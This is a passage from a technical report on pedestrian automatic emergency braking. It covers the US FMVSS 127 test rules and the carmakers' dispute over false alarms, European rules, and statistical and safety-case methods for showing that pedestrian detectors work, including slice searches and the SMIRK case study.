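These limits make results repeatable, which a legal standard needs, but they also exclude most of the difficult scenes described so far. The 7.4 m rule keeps shop windows and posters away from the track, and a dry road has no reflections. The sun rule excludes long shadows that point from a pedestrian's feet towards the camera. The rules also exclude light levels between 0.2 and 2,000 lux, so NHTSA can't test a lit crossing at night, where two cars in the IIHS clothing study failed to slow for a dummy wearing reflective strips.

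The standard also has two false-activation tests. In one, the car drives over a steel plate of the kind used to cover roadworks, 2.4 m by 3.7 m and 25 mm thick. In the other, it drives between two parked vehicles. The system fails if it adds 0.25 g (about 2.5 m/s²) or more to the braking that the driver alone would produce, so a car that brakes gently for the plate still passes.

NHTSA believes these are the most common scenes that cause false activations, and says they address known engineering problems. The steel plate mainly challenges radar, because it is a large metal object with almost no height. Neither test includes anything that looks like a person, so a car could pass both and still brake for a poster of a person.

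### The dispute over false alarms

Carmakers object most to the rule that the car may not touch the target. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) sets out their objections and the agency's replies. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents GM, Toyota, Volkswagen and others, argued that more sensitive systems would detect obstacles that aren't there, and that human drivers behind these cars could not react in time. It said NHTSA should have tried to measure this risk. Volkswagen and Toyota asked the agency to allow contact at up to 10 km/h.

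Allowing such contact would do little to reduce false alarms. If a car brakes at a constant rate a from speed v and may still be moving at speed u when it reaches the pedestrian, it can start braking later by

extra time = u² / (2 × a × v)

If a car brakes at 8 m/s² from 60 km/h, permitting an impact at 10 km/h instead of requiring a full stop gives the system only 0.03 seconds longer to start braking. That is less than the 0.05 seconds a camera needs for one image at 20 images a second. At 30 km/h the gain is 0.06 seconds, or about one image. The allowance would also cover brakes that are weaker than expected, but only by about 3% at 60 km/h.

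Carmakers have a better argument at the high test speeds. At 30 km/h, the car has to start braking 0.52 seconds before it would reach the pedestrian. Someone walking at 5 km/h who would be hit by the middle of the bumper is then 72 cm from that point, already in front of a car 1.8 m wide. At 60 km/h, the car has to start braking 1.04 seconds before, when the same person is still 1.45 m away and outside its path, so the system has to predict that they will keep walking. Volkswagen pointed out that pedestrians often change their path to avoid a collision. A car that brakes for someone who was about to stop brakes unnecessarily, even though it detected them correctly.

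The car has even less time when the pedestrian is hidden. The Alliance's simulation showed that in one version of the obstructed crossing test, the car must respond within 0.35 seconds. Waiting for up to five images, as in the three-of-five rule, could use 0.25 seconds of that.

Carmakers also wanted NHTSA to pass a car that succeeded in, for example, five of seven runs, but NHTSA refused. A car that avoids contact in 95% of runs has a 99.6% chance of succeeding in at least five of seven, but a 30% chance of hitting the target at least once. A carmaker that must avoid any failure therefore has to aim well above the required performance. Unless the detector improves, the carmaker has to make it more sensitive.

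NHTSA called the petitioners' warnings about false alarms "largely speculative". They had no data showing that false alarms would become more frequent, and the agency knew of none. Its cost analysis therefore assumed that the false-alarm rate would stay the same as in current cars. NHTSA acknowledged that dropping this assumption would reduce the estimated benefits, but it put those benefits at 17 to 21 times the costs and thought it unlikely that extra rear-end crashes would cancel them out.

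The agency also calculated the harm that a 10 km/h allowance in the pedestrian tests would cause. Each year, it would lead to 2,192 more minor injuries, 31 more moderate ones, 3 more serious ones and one more death, valued at $179.1 million in total. The allowance would be justified only if the false alarms it prevented would have caused more harm than that.

NHTSA relies on its power to investigate defects and press for recalls to deal with any remaining false alarms. It argues that false alarms occur in too many different situations for a fixed test to cover, and that carmakers have already recalled cars because of them. The Alliance considers it unfair to impose a demanding standard and then penalise carmakers for its side effects. NHTSA replied that false braking would be an engineering failure, because nothing in the standard requires it.

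NHTSA is right that a better detector could reduce both errors. Its best evidence was a car, priced below the market average, that avoided contact in all but three tests. In those three, it hit a braking car ahead at about 5 km/h or less. But the agency doesn't say how often that model brakes unnecessarily on the road. If it does so no more often than other models, the industry's main objection is much weaker. Until someone makes that comparison, assuming that the false-alarm rate won't change is as speculative as the carmakers' warnings.

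### The standard in late 2026

The Alliance sued in January 2025 to block the standard. The court paused the case the following month at the government's request, while the new administration reviewed the rule (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, 2026).

On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed giving carmakers two more years. FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years* lists the dates:

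- The deadline for large carmakers would move from 1 September 2029 to 1 September 2031.
- For small manufacturers and companies that modify vehicles, it would move from 1 September 2030 to 1 September 2032.

Despite that headline, the change is only a proposal, and the 2029 deadline applies unless NHTSA adopts it.

NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said automatic emergency braking technology "has not progressed as much as expected". According to CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026), the agency cited preliminary tests of 2025 cars, in which the systems struggled at high speeds and in low light. In 2024, by contrast, NHTSA took the good results of a few cars as proof that the whole industry could comply by 2029. Safety advocates called the proposed delay unnecessary.

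The proposal would keep the ban on contact but reopens the argument about false alarms. SlashGear's *NHTSA Proposes A New Deadline For Mandatory Automatic Emergency Brakes* reports that NHTSA is inviting evidence that unexpected braking poses a significant safety risk. The Alliance wants the standard changed, not just delayed. Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a translated Reuters report, quotes the group's president, John Bozzella, as saying that without substantial changes the standard will make cars brake erratically and frustrate drivers.

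Until the standard applies, US carmakers are bound mainly by a 2016 pledge, in which 20 of them promised to fit emergency braking to nearly all their vehicles. IIHS confirmed on 2 December 2026 that the last had done so. The pledge required little. According to ClubAlfa's *Stellantis crosses the finish line as heavy-duty trucks finally get standard AEB*, a system qualified if it reduced the car's speed by 10 mph (16 km/h) in a test at either 12 or 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both. A carmaker could meet that with a very high threshold and almost no false alarms.

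### Rules in Europe

The EU has required emergency braking for pedestrians and cyclists on new models since July 2024 and on all new cars since July 2026. The technical requirements are in UN Regulation 152, which many countries outside the EU also apply.

UN Regulation 152 is less strict than the US standard. At lower speeds the car must avoid a crossing pedestrian dummy, but at 60 km/h it may hit the dummy if it has slowed down enough. The pedestrian tests take place in daylight, and a car may repeat some failed runs. For false alarms, the carmaker must show the approval authority that the system avoids braking when there is no risk of a collision. The regulation lists situations to consider, such as turning at a junction, but it has no equivalent of the US pass-or-fail test with a steel plate.

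It also lets carmakers provide a switch to turn the system off. A driver who is tired of false alarms can use it and lose the protection, so frequent false alarms can lead to missed pedestrians. The US standard bans such a switch in ordinary cars, which removes this danger but means drivers can't turn off a badly adjusted system.

Euro NCAP's ratings have no legal force, but carmakers compete for its stars. Its 2026 protocols score crash avoidance separately from protection in a crash and include pedestrian tests by day and at night. Cars earn most of the pedestrian crash-avoidance points by braking for a dummy, so the scoring rewards sensitive systems.

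### How the tests are divided

The European rules, like the US standard, FMVSS 127, concentrate on misses. Of the eight scenarios 4activeSystems lists for FMVSS 127, three involve a vehicle ahead, three involve a pedestrian, and only two check for false activation. The imbalance is larger in practice because NHTSA can run the pedestrian tests at many speeds and in both daylight and darkness.

A few more false-activation tests would catch only systems that brake every time they encounter a particular object. If a carmaker accepts one needless emergency stop in 1,000 hours of driving, a track run of a few seconds will almost never show whether the car meets that limit. Carmakers already have a reason to prevent false alarms, since any owner may notice them, while few will ever need the car to brake for a pedestrian. Tests that concentrate on misses partly offset this incentive.

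### What owner's manuals list

Carmakers also tell owners which pedestrians their systems may not detect. CarAdvice's *AEB* reprints such a list from a Toyota manual and says that most brands have a similar one. It includes:

- people shorter than 1 m or taller than 2 m
- people in oversized clothing, such as a raincoat
- people with large bags or umbrellas
- people who are bending forward or squatting
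- people in white who look extremely bright
- people whose clothes are nearly the same colour or brightness as their surroundings
- people in the dark
- people near walls, fences or guardrails
- people who walk fast or come out from behind a vehicle
- people standing on metal, such as a manhole cover

Several of these entries match the test results. In the Canadian track tests, umbrellas and backpacks interfered with braking, and Smajić's detectors missed people with weak outlines more often. The entry for clothes that match the surroundings describes the grey coat in the shade almost exactly.

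The manhole cover shows how preventing one error might cause another. Toyota's system uses radar as well as a camera, and metal in the road reflects radar strongly. Engineers can stop a car from braking for steel plates and manhole covers by having it ignore strong reflections at road level, but it might then ignore a person standing on one. The manual doesn't explain the entry, so this is only a possible reason for it. FMVSS 127 includes separate tests with a steel plate and with a pedestrian, but none with a pedestrian on a steel plate.

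By publishing the list, Toyota acknowledges that its system can miss people whom a working camera records clearly. But the list gives no rates, so an owner can't tell whether the car misses 1% of people in raincoats or 50%. It is also too broad to guide anyone's driving, because it includes small children, people with umbrellas and everyone out after dark.

In practice, the driver has to watch for everyone on the list, which is consistent with accepting 90% detection in driver assistance. The pedestrians have not agreed to this and will probably never see the manual. A driverless car has no driver to warn, so for each entry on the list its operator would have to improve the system, slow the car down or keep it off the road.

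## What tests would show that a detector works?

Toyota's manual lists people whom its system may not detect, but doesn't say how often it misses them. Testing can answer that, as long as the claim under test is specific. "This detector works" leaves out most of what a tester needs to know:

- which pedestrians the claim covers, and whether they include children, wheelchair users or road workers
- the light, weather, roads and speeds it covers
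- the confidence threshold, and the false alarms that come with it
- whether a miss means one image or a whole encounter, in which a car approaches a pedestrian and has to stop in time
- how much evidence supports the stated rates

A carmaker could instead make a much narrower claim that a tester can check. It could claim that on dry city streets in daylight, at up to 50 km/h and a threshold of 0.4, the detector finds a walking adult in time to stop in at least 99% of encounters, and that the car makes less than one needless stop in 1,000 hours, both with 95% confidence.

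### How an average hides a slice

Suppose one encounter in 1,000 involves someone in reflective workwear at night. The detector misses all of these people and 1% of everyone else. Its overall miss rate is

0.001 × 100% + 0.999 × 1% ≈ 1.1%

Without workers in reflective workwear, the miss rate would be 1.0%, and a random test would need about 80,000 encounters to reliably distinguish that from the rate with them included. A test of 300 random encounters has a 74% chance of including nobody in reflective workwear.

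Engineers use the word "slice" for a group of cases that share a describable condition, such as people in reflective workwear. Testing a slice directly is much quicker than waiting for its cases to turn up in a general test. If a detector missed only 1% of people in reflective workwear, it would miss three out of three only once in a million sets of three tests, so three straight misses would be strong evidence that the true miss rate is higher.

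### How many encounters are enough

If a detector's true miss rate is p, the chance that it misses nobody in n independent encounters is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest miss rate that is still compatible with a perfect result at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. A perfect result in 300 encounters supports a miss rate below 1%, because a detector with a higher rate would pass such a test less than 5% of the time. Each miss during the test raises the number of encounters needed:

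| Miss rate to be shown | Encounters with no misses | Encounters with one miss | Encounters with two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | 300 | 475 | 630 |
| Below 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,750 | 6,300 |
| Below 0.01% | 30,000 | 47,500 | 63,000 |

The rule also works for false alarms, with hours in place of encounters. To show that a car makes less than one needless stop per 1,000 hours, testers need to drive it for 3,000 hours without one. At an average of 50 km/h, that is 150,000 km.

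Each slice needs its own 300 encounters to support a miss rate below 1%. If a slice makes up one encounter in 1,000, collecting 300 of them in ordinary traffic takes about 300,000 encounters, so it is easier to stage them. But staging every combination of conditions is impractical, because ten yes-or-no conditions, such as night, rain or a hidden leg, have 1,024 combinations, and at 300 runs each they would take over 300,000 runs.

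### Why images are not encounters

The rule of three requires independent trials, and consecutive images of the same person are not independent. Dollár and colleagues labelled 350,000 boxes in the Caltech videos, but these show only about 2,300 different people and groups, each visible for five seconds and labelled with about 150 boxes on average.

If a detector found every pedestrian in the 350,000 labelled boxes of Dollár and colleagues' dataset, counting each person or group once would support a miss rate below 1 in 770. Treating every box as independent would put the limit at 1 in 117,000, which is far too low because the same people appear in many boxes. Even 1 in 770 is optimistic, because the videos come from one camera in five neighbourhoods, and people filmed in the same session share the same light. Dollár and colleagues scored only every 30th image, or one per second, but most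 people still appear several times.

The extra images also show how far away the person was when the detector first found them, which determines whether the car could have stopped.

### Stating conditions and sorting results

Testing starts by defining where and when the system is meant to operate, for example "motorways in daylight, up to 130 km/h". Engineers call this the operational design domain (ODD). Excluding a condition makes it easier to show that the detector works, but the exclusion protects people only if the car can recognise that condition and stop relying on the detector.

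The next step is to sort the results by features of the person or scene. Khoshkdahan and colleagues sorted by body position, and Smajić by light and outlines. This works only for features that someone has recorded. Without labels for reflective clothing, testers can't tell how often a detector misses people who wear it, even if the dataset contains hundreds of them.

### Searching for unknown weaknesses

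Labelling clothes, age and other features by hand is expensive, so Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, used software for it. Their method has three steps:

1. CLIP, a model that matches images with written descriptions, examines a cutout of each pedestrian and assigns labels such as "young" or "dark clothes".
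2. A search program goes through every label and every pair of labels, and ranks the slices by miss rate and size.
3. The program corrects the miss rates for CLIP's mistakes.

The correction is needed because wrong labels make a weak slice look stronger. Suppose CLIP labels some people as wearing raincoats. Only a share p of them really do, and a share q of the others really don't. If the detector misses a share a of people in raincoats and b of everyone else, the observed miss rates are mixtures:

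labelled "raincoat": p × a + (1 − p) × b

labelled "no raincoat": (1 − q) × a + q × b

Solving for a gives

a = [q × (rate for "raincoat") − (1 − p) × (rate for "no raincoat")] / (p + q − 1)

With p = 0.6, q = 0.95 and observed miss rates of 20% and 5%, the corrected miss rate for raincoats is 31%. The researchers estimated p and q by checking 60 images per label by hand. The formula assumes that the detector's errors don't depend on whether CLIP labelled the person correctly. It becomes unstable when p + q is close to 1, because the labels then barely distinguish people in the slice from people outside it.

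Gannamaneni and colleagues first tested the method on 202,599 portraits of celebrities, for which human labels already existed. The image classifier they tested correctly recognised 94.4% of the portraits as people. According to the human labels, its worst slice was women in hats. It missed 69% of them, probably because it classified the hat instead. The miss rate estimated from CLIP's labels alone was 38%, and the correction raised it to 61%. The method's top seven slices included the six that were worst by the human labels.

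They also tried DOMINO, which groups similar images without a list of features. It put 64% of all the errors into one group, with descriptions such as "a photo of the vocalist person". An engineer could hardly tell from this which images to collect. But methods like DOMINO can find weaknesses that nobody thought to put on a list.

The researchers then tested three models on pedestrians, leaving out those who looked small in the image. One of the models, Faster R-CNN, draws boxes around people, and the other two mark the pixels that belong to a person. The miss rates for slices are corrected estimates.

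| Model and images | Average miss rate | Worst slice | Miss rate in that slice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, BDD100K (roads) | 5.7% | Partly hidden people in sharp focus | 22.1% |
| SETR, Cityscapes (roads) | 1.5% | Adults with dark skin | 10.5% |
| Panoptic-FCN, RailSem19 (railways) | 64.4% | Young people with dark skin | 100% |

In all three cases, performance on at least one slice is much worse than the average, but the exact figures are doubtful. The five worst slices for Faster R-CNN all consist of people in sharp focus, which is odd, since blur should make people harder to detect. CLIP was bad at judging blur in these images. Only 48% of the people it labelled as sharp were sharp, and 71% of those it labelled as blurred were blurred. The correction formula therefore divides by just 0.19, and an error of one percentage point in the observed miss rate for "sharp" people changes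 the corrected rate by nearly four points.

The Cityscapes result is more stable, because the formula divides by 0.50, and dark skin appears in all five of the worst slices. However, the images included the Cityscapes training set, so SETR had trained on many of them, and its miss rates on new streets are probably higher. In the railway result, the software must have capped the estimate at 100%, because adding the slice's reported difference from the average to the average itself gives an impossible 110%.

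A search like this also makes some slices look weak by chance. Nine yes-or-no labels give 18 single slices and 144 pairs, and a few of these will have high miss rates even if the detector is equally likely to miss a pedestrian in any of them. Engineers should therefore confirm each finding on new images.

Searching only pairs of conditions can also miss a weakness that appears only when three occur together, such as reflective strips, black clothes and low beams. The method covers only missed pedestrians. Gannamaneni and colleagues point out that searching for false alarms in the same way would require them to describe most of the other objects that could appear in a scene.

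### Changing one factor at a time

Poor results on one group of test images don't show what caused them. If a detector often misses people in dark clothes, the cause may be the clothes, or it may be poor winter light, if people wear dark clothes more often in winter. To find out, testers have to change the clothes and keep everything else the same.

A simulator can easily rerun the same street scene with the pedestrian in a different coat. It can also record each pedestrian's features, so nobody has to label them. *Assessing Systematic Weaknesses of DNNs using Counterfactuals* (2023) describes modifying the driving simulator CARLA to record these features and using the data to find several possible weaknesses.

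No general figure exists for how well simulated results carry over to real roads. Smajić found that weak outlines mattered as much in photographs as in computer-generated images, but brightness had a clear effect only in the computer-generated ones. Engineers can therefore use a simulator to find possible weaknesses, but it is a poor way to measure how often they occur. Before relying on a simulator, engineers can repeat a sample of its scenes on a track and check whether the car fails in the same ones.

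A track test uses the real camera and brakes, and a few runs can be enough to show a difference. Suppose a car stops in all five runs with a dummy in plain clothes and in none of the five runs with a dummy wearing reflective strips. If the strips made no difference, the chance that all five stops would fall in the plain-clothes runs would be 1 in 252. With three runs of each kind and the same all-or-nothing result, it would be 1 in 20.

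The same runs give only a very rough estimate of how often the car would stop for people in plain clothes, because five stops out of five are compatible with a miss rate of up to 45%.

### Monitoring cars after release

No test before release includes every kind of person and street, so carmakers also need data from cars in use. False alarms are fairly easy to record because the car can save its images whenever it brakes on its own. If the driver immediately presses the accelerator, the braking was probably unnecessary.

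A missed pedestrian is harder to record because no detection triggers the recording. The car can save images when the driver brakes hard or swerves but the detector has found nothing, or when radar registers an object that the camera missed. It can also check how early it detected the people it did find. If someone was in view from 60 m away but the first accepted box appeared at 15 m, the detector was dangerously late.

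These recordings are useful for finding new slices but not for estimating miss rates, because they leave out pedestrians whom the driver and every sensor overlooked. A perfect result in 30,000 encounters applies only to the software version tested, because retraining can cause a detector to miss people it used to find. Engineers can run the new version on old recordings, but these need to include ordinary encounters as well as past failures, or the engineers may not notice new errors.

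### When a detector fits the test

A fixed test becomes less informative the more often engineers use it. Suppose a team trains 20 versions of a detector, all with a true miss rate of 1%, and tests each on 300 encounters. Each version has about a 5% chance of a perfect result. If the results are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one version misses nobody. If the team releases that version and applies the rule of three to its result, the team will be too confident that the miss rate is below 1%.

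In 2009, Dollár and colleagues tried to prevent this by keeping the Caltech test images to themselves. Researchers had to send in their finished detectors, and the group ran the test.

Track tests have a similar weakness because carmakers know exactly what the official dummy looks like. Kidd and Spivey warned that this could encourage narrow designs, and they recommend that testing organisations add clothes that change the dummy's shape and visibility. Choosing some of the outfits at random after the car's software is final would also help.

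A test can also measure the wrong thing. Most researchers used to evaluate pedestrian detectors on windows, small sections of images that showed either a person in the centre or only background. The score depended on how well the detector told the two apart. When Dollár and colleagues ran the detectors on 288 full images instead, the ranking changed.

Two of the detectors, Shapelet and HikSvm, had learned to use differences at the edges of the windows, since only the windows with people came from pre-cropped images. On full images, the original Shapelet program missed 85% of people at one false positive per image. A corrected version missed 50%, while HOG, an older method, missed 21%. The window test also did not account for boxes of the wrong size, false detections on parts of the body, or the effects of non-maximum suppression (NMS).

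Tests on full images are now standard, but they leave out tracking, braking and the time available to stop. A better score on full images may therefore not predict better braking, just as a better score on windows did not predict results on full images.

### What the safety standards ask for

The main standard for the safety of vehicle electronics, ISO 26262, deals with malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or a programming error. A detector that misses someone on a clean image may have no malfunction. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers this case. It deals with the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), meaning protection from the danger of a system that works as designed but isn't good enough. It also covers foreseeable misuse by drivers, but not deliberate attacks.

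Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, describe the process as it stood in a draft of the standard:

1. Developers specify what the system should do.
2. They identify what could go wrong and how much harm it could cause.
3. For each serious risk, they look for conditions that could trigger it, such as a low sun.
4. They test the system in the dangerous situations they know about.
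5. They search for dangerous situations they don't yet know about, and estimate how likely the remaining ones are.

If the risk is too high at any point, they change the system and repeat the process.

Engineers can use the failures they have already found to estimate roughly how likely the next one is to have a new cause. Suppose they sort 200 failures from test drives by cause, and 30 of the causes have occurred only once. A standard statistical method, the Good–Turing estimate, puts the chance that the next failure will have a new cause at 30/200, or 15%. If that share hardly falls as testing continues, the engineers still have many causes to find. The estimate covers only failures that someone noticed, in conditions like those of the test drives.

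ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, deals specifically with AI in road vehicles. It asks developers to set safety requirements for the AI component, show that the data suit its intended use, analyse and test its errors, and plan how to monitor it after release. They must then combine this evidence into an argument that the component is safe enough. Gannamaneni and colleagues see slice searches as a source of evidence for such arguments.

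Neither document sets a maximum miss rate for pedestrians. Developers have to choose and justify their own limits, so the value of the process depends on how well they do both. Outsiders can rarely check, because carmakers seldom publish their justifications.

### SMIRK, a public safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Borg and colleagues published a complete safety case for SMIRK, an emergency braking system that runs only in a simulator. They followed AMLAS, a method from the University of York that requires 34 pieces of documentation for a machine-learning component.

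In SMIRK, a radar detects objects that the car would hit within 4 seconds. When it finds one, a small detector, YOLOv5s, checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A filter then rejects the detection if the image inside the detector's bounding box differs too much from the training data. To measure this, a second network compresses the image and reconstructs it, which works worse for unfamiliar objects. The car brakes only if the detection passes this filter and a final plausibility check.

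The stated operating conditions are narrow. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a country road, in clear daylight with the sun overhead. There is no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who is upright and either stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed.

The team considered a missed pedestrian more severe than needless braking, but noted that a driver can still brake for a pedestrian and can do nothing about a sudden needless stop. They therefore set much stricter requirements for false alarms than for missed pedestrians. The table shows three of the requirements, with results from the final, independent test of 208,884 images. The detector ran at a threshold of 0.448, which the team had chosen using other images to meet the limit on false alarms.

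| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | Detector and filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per 100 images within 80 m | 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.015 |
| Sequences of five images with at least two misses, within 80 m | 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector alone produced too many false alarms. The filter reduced them by more than 90%, but made misses within 50 m about 18 times as common. Borg and colleagues conclude that the detector and filter together meet every requirement, but they exceed the limit in the last row. The written requirement allows two or more misses in 1% of sequences, while the results tables use a limit of 3%.

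Nearly all of the additional misses were in the male slice, where the filter raised the number of misses from 54 (0.08%) to 2,600 (3.8%). For women, misses rose only from 74 to 87. The test images contained three simulated people: a woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker. The male slice therefore contained only the construction worker. The filter probably rejected him because he looked different from the three people in the training data, who wore casual or business clothes. The team's log of known errors lists children and partly visible people, but not the construction worker.

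Once the filter rejects an object, it keeps rejecting it, so its errors can also last for a whole encounter. Even so, the complete system braked for the construction worker in all four basic driving scenarios that included him.

The team ran 25 such scenarios with pedestrians and 13 with geometric shapes, then repeated them all with slightly different speeds and distances. SMIRK detected every pedestrian as soon as the radar triggered the check, and never braked for a shape. It still hit two pedestrians in the first 25 runs, both of whom started within 20 m of the car. The team chose the scenarios to cover many combinations of conditions, so the 50 runs with pedestrians aren't a random sample of encounters. If they were, they would support a rate of failed detections below about 6%.

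The large number of test images also makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because the images come from fewer than 1,900 simulated runs and only three people. Even if SMIRK had detected three randomly chosen people perfectly, that result would be compatible with failing on up to 63% of other people.

The safety case leaves out most of the causes of error on clean images. The sun is overhead, so there are no long shadows, and the scenes contain no shop windows, posters or mannequins. The only objects that could cause a false alarm are spheres, cubes, cones, pyramids and cylinders. All pedestrians reflect radar in the same way, and so do all the shapes. Borg and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and say that nobody should use SMIRK in a real car. Because they published the requirements, data and results, readers can find problems such as the changed limit and the construction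 worker. Finding such problems would be much harder with a commercial system.

### Whether crash statistics are enough

One objection to these tests is that every detector fails for some people, and what matters is whether fewer people get hurt. A car that hits every dummy in reflective strips may still save many people in ordinary coats. Crash statistics measure the effect on safety directly, with real drivers, streets and clothes. Pedestrian AEB works by this standard, since the IIHS study found 27% fewer pedestrian crashes.

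This is a strong argument for fitting AEB. A list of failures can't refute it, because the list doesn't show how often each failure occurs or how many crashes the system prevents. But detailed tests are still necessary. The 27% average included unlit roads, where the system had no benefit, and the researcher saw this only after sorting the crashes by lighting.

Crashes in darkness are common enough to study with crash data, but many other conditions are too rare. If one pedestrian crash in 1,000 involves someone in reflective workwear, a study of 1,500 crashes will include one or two, too few for any conclusion. A track test can show whether a detector misses people in reflective workwear in an afternoon, before anyone gets hurt. Crash data also describe cars that have been on the road for years, often with older software, and contain little information about needless braking.

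For driverless cars, waiting for crash statistics takes even longer. Human drivers in the US kill roughly one pedestrian per 400 million miles. By the rule of three, a driverless fleet would have to cover about 1.2 billion miles without killing a pedestrian to show at 95% confidence that its rate is lower. Injuries are more common, so a comparison based on them would take less time, but they are still too rare to use for assessing each software update.

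Crash statistics are more useful as a check on the tests. If cars that stop for dummies in reflective workwear hit as many road workers as other cars do, the test is probably measuring the wrong thing.
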